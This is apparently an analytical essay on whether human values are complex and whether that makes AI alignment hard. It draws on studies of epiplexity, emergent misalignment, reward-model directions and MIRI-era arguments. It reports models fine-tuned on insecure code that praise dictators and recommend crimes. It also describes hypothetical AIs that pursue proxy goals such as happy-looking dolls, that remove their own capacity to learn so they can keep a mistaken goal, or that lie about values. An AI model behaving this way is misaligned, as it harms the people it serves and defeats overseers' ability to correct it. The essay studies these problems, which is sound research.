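Finzi and colleagues have tried to measure what such an observer can learn. Their measure, epiplexity, separates the structure that the observer can find in some data from the part that looks random to it. An observer is allowed any program q that predicts the data X and runs within T steps. The best program, q*, is the one that minimises

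|q| + E[log₂ 1/q(X)]

and the epiplexity is its length, S_T(X) = |q*|. The first term is the length of the program. The second is the average number of bits it takes to record the data for someone who already has the program and its predictions. A good program is worth its length only if it saves more bits than it costs. Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity because no program helps to predict them, and a row of identical digits has almost none because a tiny program predicts it perfectly.

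Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks to predict cellular automata, which are rows of cells that turn on or off at each step depending on their own state and their two neighbours'. A rule gives one yes-or-no answer for each of the eight possible neighbourhoods, so every rule takes exactly 8 bits to specify. The networks saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict it after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces repetitive patterns, which the networks soon predicted perfectly. They made no progress with rule 30. With rule 54 they kept improving as they got more computing power, and learned a great deal of structure.

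These rules are all equally short, but one gave the networks little to learn, another gave them only noise, and a third gave them a lot to learn. A process's simplicity is therefore a very poor guide to how complex its product will look to an observer who can't run the process in full.

In a further experiment with rule 54, some networks had to predict the final row directly, while others could write out the intermediate rows one after another. The first group couldn't work through all the steps, so they had to learn shortcuts, probably including which patterns travel along the row and what happens when two of them collide. The second group did worse than the first below a certain amount of computing power. Above it, they suddenly did better and their epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had found the short rule and had enough computing power to apply it repeatedly.

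Finzi and colleagues say such drops are uncommon, and they expect more computing power to reveal more structure in natural data. This seems the better guess for human values too. A system that understood people better would probably notice more distinctions that matter to them before it found a short formula that explains those distinctions, if it ever found one.

Prediction can also require skills that played no part in producing the data. A reader who wants to name the culprit in a murder mystery has to reason from the clues, even though the author may have picked the culprit first and planted the clues afterward. In one experiment, a program generated sequences of symbols from a table of probabilities, and networks saw the table with some parts missing. To predict well, the networks had to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence itself. They learned to do this, although the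 program that generated the data never had to estimate anything.

A drive for approval might make a man boast at dinner, work late and lie about his golf score. It may take only a few lines to describe how the drive produces this behaviour, but anyone trying to infer his values has to work back to the drive from behaviour that envy, ambition or boredom could also explain.

These results support the general point more strongly than they support any conclusion about values. The measurements are estimates from training networks, and nobody has measured the epiplexity of human values. Finzi and colleagues have also proved less than they observed. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size, which is very slow growth. They only conjecture that no general rule keeps epiplexity close to the length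 of the program that generated the data. But AlphaZero and rule 54 are enough to show that a short process does not guarantee a short practical description of what it produces.

### Describing values to something that already has human concepts

Nobody has to derive human values from scratch, because billions of people already have them. In Bennett's example, a flask of sterile broth will almost never produce a bacterial culture, but it does so easily after someone adds a single bacterium. The bacterium is the result of a very long history, and copying it is quick. Similarly, a description of human values can be short when the recipient already has most of what it needs.

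The conditional complexity K(V|M) is the length of the shortest program that outputs V, a description of what humans value, when given M as input. Here M is a trained model that already represents human concepts. Suppose M contains a million concepts and one of them matches V exactly. The program then needs only 20 bits to identify that concept, plus a short instruction to read it out, even though V takes 13,333 bits to describe without M.

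The remaining bits haven't disappeared. M and the pointer together form a description of V, so

K(V) ≤ K(M) + K(V|M) + c

If K(V) is 13,333 and K(V|M) is 20, the model M must have a complexity of at least about 13,300 bits. The model got this information from its training data, and the people who wrote the data got it from their genomes and lives. Human values can therefore take thousands of bits to describe from scratch but only 20 bits to specify to this model.

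People rely on the same effect. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* guesses that a handful of parenting books, perhaps ten megabytes with illustrations, can noticeably improve how someone raises a child. The books can be short because their readers already know things like what a frightened child looks like. For a machine without that background, the post proposes supplying a language model and not counting its complexity, since other people will build one anyway. A commenter on the post thinks the complexity of values relative to a snapshot of the internet is much lower than K(V) and much more relevant to systems that have learned from such data.

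A short pointer can refer to a complex concept. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* offers some hope, based on signs that trained models handle judgements of good and bad along only a few internal directions. The objecting commenter answers that models probably have just one or a few directions for "elephant" as well. Nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it a single number, because the number identifies elephants only inside a model that has already learned about trunks, herds and ivory. The post's author accepts that each dimension can have a long description, though not an arbitrarily long one.

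How much a pointer saves also depends on computing power. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, discusses a program that simulates financial crises. A learner can discover a lot from the program's output, but if the learner also receives the code, the information left to discover can fall sharply. This happens only if the learner has enough computing power to use the code. An observer who knows the 8 bits of rule 54 but can't compute 48 steps still has to learn the shortcuts. Similarly, the human genome would be a poor choice of M for any real computer, however few extra bits V would need in principle. A useful M must contain human concepts in a form that a computer can read out quickly.

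Short pointers are also easy to get wrong. When a long description gives each value its own few hundred bits, one wrong bit will often damage only one value, but one wrong bit in a 20-bit pointer selects a different concept altogether. That concept could be silly enough that people would reject it at once, or it could be "what people say they approve of", which gives the right answer most of the time.

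Finding the right pointer needn't take long in principle. A well-chosen yes-or-no question about an imagined outcome could rule out half the remaining concepts, so 20 questions could narrow a million concepts to one. But this works only if the concepts differ on cases people can judge. A concept that leaves out consciousness may match the right one on every case anyone thinks to ask about.

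## What trained language models show about the two claims

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. During training it receives the start of a passage and gives a probability to every possible next word. The less probability it gave to the word that really came next, the larger its error:

L = −log p(next word | the words so far)

The training program then adjusts each connection strength by the same one-line rule that trained the face recogniser, repeating this over terabytes of text. The rule contains nothing about right and wrong. But somewhere in the text, a woman lies to her dying father about money and feels "guilty" for years. A network that has learned how people regard such lies will give the word "guilty" a higher probability there than one that hasn't.

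Language models are therefore a large-scale test of whether a short learning rule and a long record of human life can yield detailed judgements about values. They are also the obvious candidates for M, the trained model that would let someone specify human values with a short pointer.

Most of a trained language model's ability comes from its training text. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried many ways of getting a network called Olmo 3 7B to solve school maths problems. Its best score was 1.1% with random connection strengths and 67.6% after pre-training, the main stage of training on text, with no change to its design.

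### Do models judge actions as people do?

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether a learner that groups actions as people do can more easily learn which ones people approve of. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People in the United States scored each action from 0 to 100 for morality and rated how similar the actions were to one another.

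A simple learning program then chose actions and received people's morality scores as its reward. It predicted similar scores for similar actions, using similarity ratings from a language model. The program made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

The more closely a language model's similarity ratings agreed with people's, the better the program did on the new actions (the correlation was 0.63). The program needs some way to group actions. When it grouped them by the number of characters in each description, 594 of its 1,000 choices during learning were actions that people had scored below 50, compared with 38 when it used people's own similarity ratings.

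Wynn and colleagues found the same pattern on new actions for honesty, loyalty and most of the other qualities they tested, but not for how difficult an action is. The results during learning were less consistent. For morality, the programs with more human-like ratings chose slightly more bad actions while they were still learning, so the benefit was mainly in applying what they had learned to new cases.

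Nine chat models also played a version of the game directly. Each one received a list of earlier actions with their scores and picked the next action from ten options. Most of them averaged fewer than one bad action, and the worst averaged 2.9. The models did so well in this 2024 experiment that Wynn and colleagues wanted a harder test. Agreeing with the average American rater about stealing is an easy test, and the experiment included no cases that deeply divided the raters. Still, the models made these judgements without anyone writing down a rule for them.

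### How many bits does a trained model still need?

If a trained model already contains most of what a task requires, a short addition should be enough to make it perform the task. A version of this idea, called the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that models learn nearly all their knowledge in pre-training and that later training mostly brings it out.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues turn the hypothesis into a claim about program length, using a relative of conditional complexity that allows for imperfect answers:

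C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : P, given θ, scores at least δ on T }

Here T is a task, δ is a target score, θ is the trained model and P is a program that can use it. As with K, the length of any program that reaches the target is an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs that contained a prompt, a compressed set of training examples, or a small set of extra connection strengths to add to the model.

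Very short programs improved performance substantially. The three pre-trained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the maths problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. On English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard scale that compares the output with human translations.

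The last few points required much longer programs. A program of 151 kilobytes, nearly 300 times as long, raised Olmo 3 32B's score only from 72.2% to 78.4%. SmolLM3, a smaller model, kept improving at maths until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. After its developers trained it further, SmolLM3 did even better, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference. The further training had put the information into the model, and some of it came from practice material the developers had included for the same tests.

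None of these tasks concerns values, so we can't conclude that a pointer to human values would take 4,000 bits. The counts also exclude the standard software libraries the programs use and the effort of finding a good program. But if values are like maths in this respect, a few hundred bytes would be enough to get a model to judge ordinary cases well, and most of the length would be needed for unusual cases. That would be a problem for anyone worried about fragility, because a small omission could do the most damage in those cases.

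### Bad advice that spreads

An accidental finding gives more direct evidence about values. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. Fine-tuning is extra training on a smaller set of examples, usually to teach a model a particular skill or manner. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when people asked it about things unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. It appeared in 20% of answers to eight questions they had selected, and in 6% of answers to a broader set of 48 that they had fixed beforehand. When the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

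One explanation is that good behaviour in different areas depends on the same part of a model's internal activity. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that training for safe behaviour builds up a few shared directions in this activity, and that narrow training on bad code weakens or reverses them. A direction is a pattern of activity across the network's units that can be more or less strongly present.

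Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such directions in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answer twice, once with instructions that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with instructions that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Any difference in the model's activity therefore had to come from the description. He repeated this with many answers in four areas, including code and sports, and kept the four main directions of difference in each. The overlap between areas averaged 0.51, on a scale where 1 means identical. Two random sets of four directions would have an expected overlap of 0.0008, because the activity had 5,120 dimensions.

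Fine-tuning on bad examples normally made 27.7% of the model's answers broadly misaligned. When he removed the shared directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, none were misaligned. Removing the same number of random directions did not change the rate. Adding the shared directions to a model that had not been trained on the bad examples also produced misaligned answers, up to 45.4% of all its answers when he added the largest amount.

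These effects are strong, but removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the bad examples. It may therefore have blocked learning from those examples altogether, rather than only stopping the behaviour from generalising. All the results come from one model. When Nadaf fine-tuned that model on insecure code and on the educational version of the same code, the educational version led to slightly more misaligned answers (4.5% to 8.0%, against 1.8% to 5.2%), the reverse of what Betley and colleagues had found.

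It also isn't clear where the directions come from, because Nadaf extracted them from a model that its developers had already trained to behave well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activity on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how badly it would answer them afterward. This worked even with activity from the pre-trained version, so some of the structure probably comes from ordinary text.

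### How many directions do preferences take?

Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a network that scores answers roughly as people would. The last step of such a network usually multiplies a long list of internal numbers by a list of weights and adds up the results. A human preference is then a single direction w, and the score of an answer y to a question x is

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

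where φ(x, y) is the list of internal numbers.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, asked whether one direction is enough. They took about 550,000 pairs of answers, where a person or another model had preferred one answer in each pair, and computed the difference in φ between the two. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. A small reward model, Gemma-2B-RM, has 2,048 such directions.

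The top direction alone picked the better answer in 73.5% of cases on a general test, compared with 73.3% for a weight list trained in the usual way on the same pairs. Preferences look one-dimensional in these averages, which can obscure differences between kinds of questions. On questions about which answer was funnier, the trained weight list was right 69.0% of the time and another of the directions 96.4%.

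Luo and colleagues then combined 100 directions, using five examples of each kind of preference to set each direction's weight. On a test that covers humour, storytelling, scientific rigour and similar qualities, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 90.0%. Adding more directions stopped helping at around 100. Some of the gain came just from having many directions to weight, since 100 random directions reached 84.8% with the same model. Luo and colleagues conclude that a single direction can't represent the range of human preferences.

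Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, reports a smaller number, four components of one layer's activity. He ran the same text through two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, from before and after its developers trained it to follow instructions. He then copied the layer's activity from the later version into the earlier one and measured how far this shifted the earlier version towards answers that people had preferred. Copying only the four main components had nearly the same effect as copying all of the activity (161.6 against 160.3 on his measure).

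This result is more surprising if those four components contain little of the activity. The paper's text gives their share as about 15% of the variance, but one of its tables lists a variance ratio of 0.986. If 15% is right, a small part of the activity produces nearly all of the effect, but if 98.6% is right, Chaudhury copied almost all of the activity and the result could hardly have come out differently. The study used one small model and 80 pairs of answers, so it is weak evidence either way.

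### A direction for goodness and a direction for elephants

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites the work of Luo and Chaudhury as evidence that human values have few dimensions, and a commenter on the post cites emergent misalignment as further evidence. The commenter reasons that if a single direction can turn a model from good to bad, only an extremely small part of the model's activity underlies its understanding of morality.

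The objection about elephants applies to all of this evidence, since a single number can pick out a concept only for a model that already has it. The number of dimensions and the length of a description are separate quantities. A tax bill is a single number, but calculating it takes thousands of pages of tax code. Conversely, a contest rule that adds up the marks of a thousand judges, weighted equally, has a thousand dimensions and fits in a sentence. So models could represent goodness along one direction even if goodness takes a billion bits to define.

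The directions that Nadaf found show that the two kinds of complexity have little to do with each other. Each direction is a list of 5,120 numbers, so four of them at 16 bits per number take 327,680 bits, about 25 times Yudkowsky's illustrative figure for all of human morality. Yet anyone who has the model can find them again by comparing reckless speakers with cautious ones, a procedure that takes perhaps a page to describe. Neither length measures how many bits it takes to define recklessness, because the model supplies the definition.

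Some evidence also suggests that the direction isn't where the model stores its concept. Nadaf tried three ways of editing a misaligned model's weights to remove the bad disposition, and none worked. After the most precise edit, about 97% of the pattern formed again in the space the edit had cleared, so the rest of the network could evidently still produce it.

The participant who had raised emergent misalignment accepted most of the objection. They now think a model's concept of goodness consists of the connection strengths that the direction activates. They still think the concept can't be very large, since everything a model with 8 billion connections has learned fits into 8 gigabytes. That limit is loose, because 8 gigabytes is 64 billion bits, or ten times the human genome. They would like to measure what fraction of a model's connections are used for a given concept, which would come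 much closer to a description length than any count of directions.

They also guess that fewer than ten directions would explain most of the variation in how people rank actions. Luo and colleagues' result suggests that it takes more, at least for ranking a chatbot's answers. But the number needed depends on how fine the distinctions are. One direction may be enough to separate help from harm, while separating a kind joke from a cruel one could take several more.

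### How many demonstrations would a learner need?

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* also argues that if human values had many dimensions, no machine could learn them by example, because it would need too many examples. The argument relies on a formula from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), which studied how a machine could learn a task by watching an expert.

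Suppose that the expert is a driver. Abbeel and Ng assume that the driver is trying to get as much reward as possible, and that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, such as speed, distance to the car in front and whether the car is on the road:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

The learner isn't given the weights. From m of the expert's drives, it estimates how much of each feature the expert collects on average, with each step discounted by a factor γ relative to the one before. It then searches for a way of driving that collects about the same amounts. If the amounts match, the learner and the expert earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. The learner can therefore drive as well as the expert without learning what the expert wanted.

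Enough demonstrations for this are

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k / δ)

where ε is the error that the learner may make and δ is the chance that it does worse than that. The post uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With γ = 0.99, which means looking about 100 steps ahead, ε(1 − γ) is 0.001 and its square is one millionth. For ten features, m is then 20 million times ln(400), which is 5.99, or about 120 million. For a thousand features it is 2 billion times ln(40,000), which is 10.6, or about 21 billion.

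| | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 (about 10 steps) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| γ = 0.99 (about 100 steps) | 120 million | 21 billion |

The post concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples. But the formula gives a number of samples that is enough for one method, and other methods may need fewer. The table also shows that the assumed horizon matters nearly as much as the number of features. Looking 10 steps ahead instead of 100 cuts the number of samples by a factor of 100, while going from a thousand features to ten cuts it by a factor of 177.

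The strong dependence on k comes from the way the method measures error. When a learner estimates one feature from m samples, the chance of an error larger than ε is at most 2·exp(−mε²/2). For k features, the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to δ gives

m = 2 ln(2k / δ) / ε²

in which k appears only inside the logarithm. The extra factor of k comes in when small errors in all the features could add up, so that each estimate has to be more precise. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) includes that factor, and it too says only that this many samples are enough.

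*Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019) shows that if the weights are never negative and add up to one, the errors can't accumulate, and the shorter formula is enough. With the same ε and δ, that formula gives about 1,200 samples for ten features and 2,120 for a thousand, so a hundred times as many features needs less than twice as many samples. This growth can be compared with the growth in the table, but the totals can't, because each sample here is a single moment of the expert's behaviour rather than a whole demonstration.

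A bigger gap between the formula and human values is that the method assumes somebody has already supplied the features. "Is anyone being humiliated?" would count as one feature out of k, although defining humiliation might take more bits than all the weights combined. So values may take many bits to describe even when k is small, and a large k doesn't show that they are impossible to learn. Language models also get evidence that the formula ignores, since people often write down what they value and why.

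The post suggests a good test, which is to ask people to compare pairs of options and see how quickly a model gets better at predicting the next answer. If there are about ten dimensions, the model should stop improving after roughly 150 comparisons. Luo and colleagues saw something similar on their general test, where accuracy levelled off after about 15 examples of each kind. But those examples only set the balance between directions already learned from half a million comparisons, so they don't show how many comparisons it takes to learn the directions.

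### The value or something that goes with it

A model that makes the right judgements on familiar cases may have learned the value behind them or only something that usually accompanies it. Suppose a woman always picks doctors who take time to explain her options, and they all happen to work in family medicine. An assistant that learned from her choices could recommend other doctors who explain things well, or it could recommend more family doctors and never send her to a specialist.

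*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) builds this ambiguity into a test. Each question describes a user's choice between two AI tools. In the examples, the user always picks the tool with the same value and the same superficial feature. The user might, for instance, choose a tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. After seeing 5, 20 or 40 such choices, the model has to predict what the user will choose when the features are swapped, so that the tool that avoids harm now writes informally.

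Across more than 100,000 trials, nine models followed the value only 30% of the time. Chance would be 50%, so they clearly favoured the superficial feature. More examples made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The rate fell to 25% when the models wrote out their reasoning, and rose to only 33% when they were told to go by the deeper value. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may do better.

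The score is easy to overinterpret, because examples that all fit both explanations can't show which one is right. Someone who has picked the formal tool forty times may really like formality. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction based on the value isn't always the reasonable one. Their checks on human participants don't show how people would do on the same test, because those participants knew the user's values beforehand or knew which combinations to look for. Ambiguity is a weaker excuse for the 33% result, since the instruction had made clear which explanation to use.

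The models had the relevant concepts. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told them which values were involved, they matched the options to those values with high accuracy. But they were bad at inferring an unstated value from someone's choices. This fits Arbital's warning that examples teach an AI only the distinctions that make a difference somewhere in the data.

This also affects the hope that a few bits of information could point a model to the right concept. If those bits come from examples of people's choices, the model may select formality instead of kindness. Describing the value in words partly avoids this problem, as long as the people describing it know what they value. Even a model that has the right concept might not act on it.

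### From the models back to people

Language models are good evidence that a machine can learn human values even if their description is long, but poor evidence that the description is short. You would expect to see a several-gigabyte model that judges well whether human values need a million bits or only a thousand. The models count against the content claim only if someone takes it to mean that a machine can't acquire human value concepts unless a programmer writes them out, which Arbital's version of the claim doesn't include.

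Language models bear on the process claim because they learned what people value without much of the human process that produces those values. No engineer gave them a circuit for pain, hunger or a friend's smile, and pre-training rewards only good predictions of the next word. This suggests that learning what people value doesn't require a copy of the human drives.

But the people who wrote the text had those drives. A model trained on cookbooks can learn that lemon goes with fish without being able to taste either, because generations of cooks could. Its success isn't evidence of how complicated taste is. Similarly, a language model learns the results of the human process second-hand, and it could do this whether that process is simple or complex.

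People also need far less text than the terabytes used to train a language model, and children have firm views about fairness before they can read. Something else must make up the difference. It could be a better learning procedure, the innate drives, or what children see and do with other people, but we can't determine which by studying a network that learned from text alone.

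## Does it follow from complex values that alignment is hard?

People who think alignment is hard often begin with the complexity of human values. Written out in steps, their argument looks something like this:

1. Human values need a long description.
2. If an AI is powerful enough to decide what the future looks like, its preferences must contain the information in that description, or the future will go badly.
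3. Getting that information into an AI's preferences is hard.
4. Therefore alignment is hard.

The content claim is the first step, and together with the fragility of value, it supports the second. It doesn't support the third, because a long description can be easy to copy. To conclude that alignment is hard, the argument therefore needs another premise about how the information gets into the AI.

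Complex values imply that alignment is hard if any one of three further claims is true. The first is that programmers would have to write human values out by hand. The second is that a system can acquire them only by going through something like the human process, which is too complicated to copy. The third is that a system can know everything about what people value without caring about any of it, and nobody has a dependable way to make it care.

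Writing values by hand is hard only if their description is long. If people valued only winning at chess, a programmer could quickly write their values down. But a machine can know what people value without caring about it, even when those values are simple. If nobody knows how to give a machine a goal that it keeps as it becomes more capable, then even a machine meant to care only about chess is unsafe. Complexity might make this problem worse but doesn't cause it.

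### What the early texts assumed

Much of the early writing on alignment came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) summarizes its case. Two of the theses are the complexity and fragility of value. The other three are that AI could improve itself very quickly, that a highly intelligent system could have almost any preferences, and that most goals give a system reasons to seek resources such as matter and energy.

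The complexity thesis appears there with the consequence that a superintelligence with randomly generated preferences wouldn't do anything people find worthwhile, because it would be very unlikely to hit on the right preferences by accident. This is surely correct. The chance of producing one particular 13,333-bit description (Yudkowsky's illustrative figure) by tossing coins is 1 in 2^13,333. But nobody plans to choose an AI's goals at random, and this calculation doesn't apply to someone deliberately trying to give an AI the right preferences.

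MIRI draws two further conclusions, which it calls lemmas. One is that an AI will turn out badly if its programmers give it a grab-bag of good-sounding ideas. This conclusion does depend on human values being complex, but it applies only to programmers who write the goals themselves. MIRI's remedy is "indirect normativity", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying goals by reference to people, as coherent extrapolated volition does.

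The other lemma is that a friendly AI takes a large but limited amount of extra work, partly because the goals are hard to get right. MIRI thinks the more important reason is probably that the rest of the AI must be designed cleanly enough to keep those goals unchanged while it rewrites itself a billion times. An AI with one simple goal would face the same problem of keeping it unchanged.

Arbital relies on complexity more directly. Its page grants that the possibility of a paperclip maximiser doesn't show that a good AI is hard to build. If an AI that pursued what is valuable were barely more complex than one that pursued diamonds, building it might not be especially hard. The page then uses complexity of value to argue that building a good AI is hard, because niceness takes a lot of work to specify. That follows if a programmer has to specify it, but not if the AI learns its goals from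 people, a case the complexity of value thesis leaves out.

MIRI's researchers didn't assume that anyone would write values by hand. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* compares the task to recognising cats. Programming a rule that picks out cats in pictures is implausibly difficult, but people can build a system that learns to do it, and the researchers thought a system could also learn human intentions from examples. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), also written at MIRI, makes the same comparison and then lists what Soares thinks would still be difficult.

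Soares begins with Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then build a more intelligent one to produce as much happiness as possible. Soares expects the result to be vast numbers of cheap animatronic dolls. He imagines the possible outcomes along three axes: the number of human-shaped things that look happy, their average size, and how much they matter morally. In nearly all of human experience, the things that looked happy were people, so only their number varied much. The system's goal is only to increase that number, which is highest when the things are tiny dolls that don't matter morally at all. If the dolls were forbidden, the system would look for another way to reach a high number.

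Learning from examples doesn't automatically avoid this. Soares retells a parable about a program that seemed to recognise tanks hidden in woods but had only learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Similarly, examples of happy people and suffering people might teach an AI to value dolls, because nobody would think to include a happy-looking doll and label it worthless.

Complexity matters here even if nobody writes the values out by hand. MIRI's researchers say it is hard to create a set of examples that covers every relevant dimension of human value, for the same reason that it is hard to specify values directly. The more independent dimensions there are, the more of them people will forget. The researchers therefore want a learner that detects what its examples leave open and asks about it. Soares worries that it might spend a week asking about the wind and another week asking about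 elevation before it asked whether happy things need brains.

The agenda also suggests why this might be manageable. It doesn't take a detailed understanding of psychology to guess that people care more about whether the happy figures are human than about whether there is a breeze, and present language models can easily make that guess. So there has been a lot of progress on the difficulty that comes most directly from complexity, though a model that guesses well about dolls could still miss a dimension that no one has thought of.

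The other difficulties Soares describes don't depend on complexity. Suppose programmers want an AI to make diamonds, a goal that fits in one line, and teach it to count carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Later the AI develops a better theory of physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. It may then find no "atoms" in its model of the world, and so have no preference between almost any two outcomes.

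An AI may also have a reason to stop learning. If it rates dolls highly, it can foresee that more examples would lower that rating and lead to fewer dolls, so it might remove the part of itself that learns from examples. An AI with any mistaken goal, simple or complex, could reason this way.

Both MIRI texts also distinguish knowing what was intended from caring about it. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't conclude that contraception is wrong. Likewise, Soares writes, a system that understands human intentions won't pursue them unless people build it to. So these texts rely partly on the number of things examples can miss, and partly on problems that would affect any goal. None of them relies on the claim that humans acquire values through a complicated process.

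### Did alignment researchers assume a complex process?

Pope thinks many people in the alignment community assume that humans learn values through processes that are complex, hard to replicate, and full of quirks left over from evolution. If he is right, people who called alignment hard may have relied on that assumption without writing it down.

His example, the passage about Einstein and the deer hunters, comes from Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model*, which is about how far intelligence could extend beyond the human range. Yudkowsky draws a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, the last two almost touching, and continues it a long way to the right. He calculates that if an important insight takes five minutes, someone awake for sixteen hours a day has time for 5,760 of them a month. Human scientists have far fewer. Just before mentioning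 the deer, Yudkowsky says this is because people aren't adapted for scientific research.

So the passage is about how inefficiently people reason, and the essay doesn't discuss how they come to care about anything. It does show that Yudkowsky saw the brain as highly specialised, since he guesses that most of people's intelligence is needed to argue for a larger share of the meat. Someone who sees human reasoning that way may well see how people acquire values similarly. But this is a guess about one man's background beliefs, and it can't establish what the field as a whole assumed.

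Some of what other researchers wrote doesn't fit the charge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan for training AI systems on people's judgements, starts from the intuition that learning what others intend is easy enough for most humans. It adds that machine learning has handled other fuzzy concepts well, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. This doesn't contradict the process claim, because learning what other people want isn't the same as coming to want things oneself. But it does show that some researchers planned to get values into an AI without copying the human process.

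Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, written at MIRI, comes closer to contradicting it. The paper defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, a term from the study of how machines learn by reward. This makes a general learning mechanism central to human values, which is close to Pope's view, although Sotala also draws on research into emotion and moral psychology.

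Pope's charge therefore misdescribes MIRI's published argument, though it may fairly describe attitudes that people expressed informally. The process claim would also matter in a narrower debate about whether people could give an AI good values by raising it like a child. A critic might reply that a child is born with social drives that the AI lacks, and the strength of this reply depends on how many such drives there are and how hard they are to build. MIRI's published argument hardly changes if the human process turns out to be simple.

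### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

Matthew Barnett made a more damaging criticism in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argued that OpenAI's GPT-4, released that year, should lead people at MIRI to think alignment is easier than they had thought. He says at the start that he isn't claiming MIRI expected advanced AI to misunderstand human values, and he grants that its researchers always saw a further difficulty in making an AI care about those values.

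Barnett's claim is about value specification, which he distinguishes from understanding values and from caring about them. An AI might understand human values perfectly but lie about them or stay silent, whereas specification requires a function that people can consult. He says that GPT-4 came close to providing one. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, in words that anyone could check, and it usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate value function, meaning one about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement.

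The historical record supports Barnett's claim that MIRI thought specifying the right objective was hard. Barnett cites a 2017 talk in which Soares used an example from the film *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse gets a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and the first problem he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He also distinguished finding the right objective from making a system pursue it, and said that MIRI worked on both. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) likewise lists specifying the right kind of objective as one of two major technical obstacles.

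He suspects that MIRI's researchers expected machines to understand language only shortly before they matched humans' general abilities, too late for that understanding to be useful. In 2010 Yudkowsky applauded someone's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, acknowledged that the two of them didn't expect AI to be so good at language so early, and that this changed some of their models of AI.

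An argument Bensinger had made ten years before depends heavily on the order of events. He imagined programmers writing goals for an early AI that would later improve itself into a superintelligence. The superintelligence would know exactly what they had meant, but it would still have the goals they actually wrote and no reason to replace them. The programmers couldn't use its understanding to write the goals, because they had to write them before that understanding existed. Barnett notes that this system does care about the goals its programmers gave it, but not about what they intended.

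But if a system understands what people value while it is still too weak to harm anyone, programmers can use that understanding to shape its goals or those of its successors. One participant in a related discussion described the older view as a paradox. An AI had to understand human values before it could care about them, but an AI capable enough to understand them would be deadly if it didn't care. Language models seem to have resolved this paradox by coming to understand human values before becoming capable enough to be deadly. This is the best reason for optimism to come out of the dispute, regardless of who predicted what.

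Barnett concludes that because human values are complex, we should have AIs learn them instead of coding them from scratch, but that this complexity implies little else about whether alignment is hard. He seems right if "values" means ordinary people's judgements.

### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. In his view, the long description has to get into the AI's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compares progress in prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might contain ball bearings, but their friction was never the reason nobody could build it. His 2024 note on the Outcome Pump essay takes the same position.

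Barnett replied that Yudkowsky had refuted a claim Barnett never made. That is true of much of what Yudkowsky wrote, but part of it does apply to Barnett's argument. A function that people can consult doesn't make an AI care about the answers, and Yudkowsky thinks the amount of information involved makes it harder to get an AI to care.

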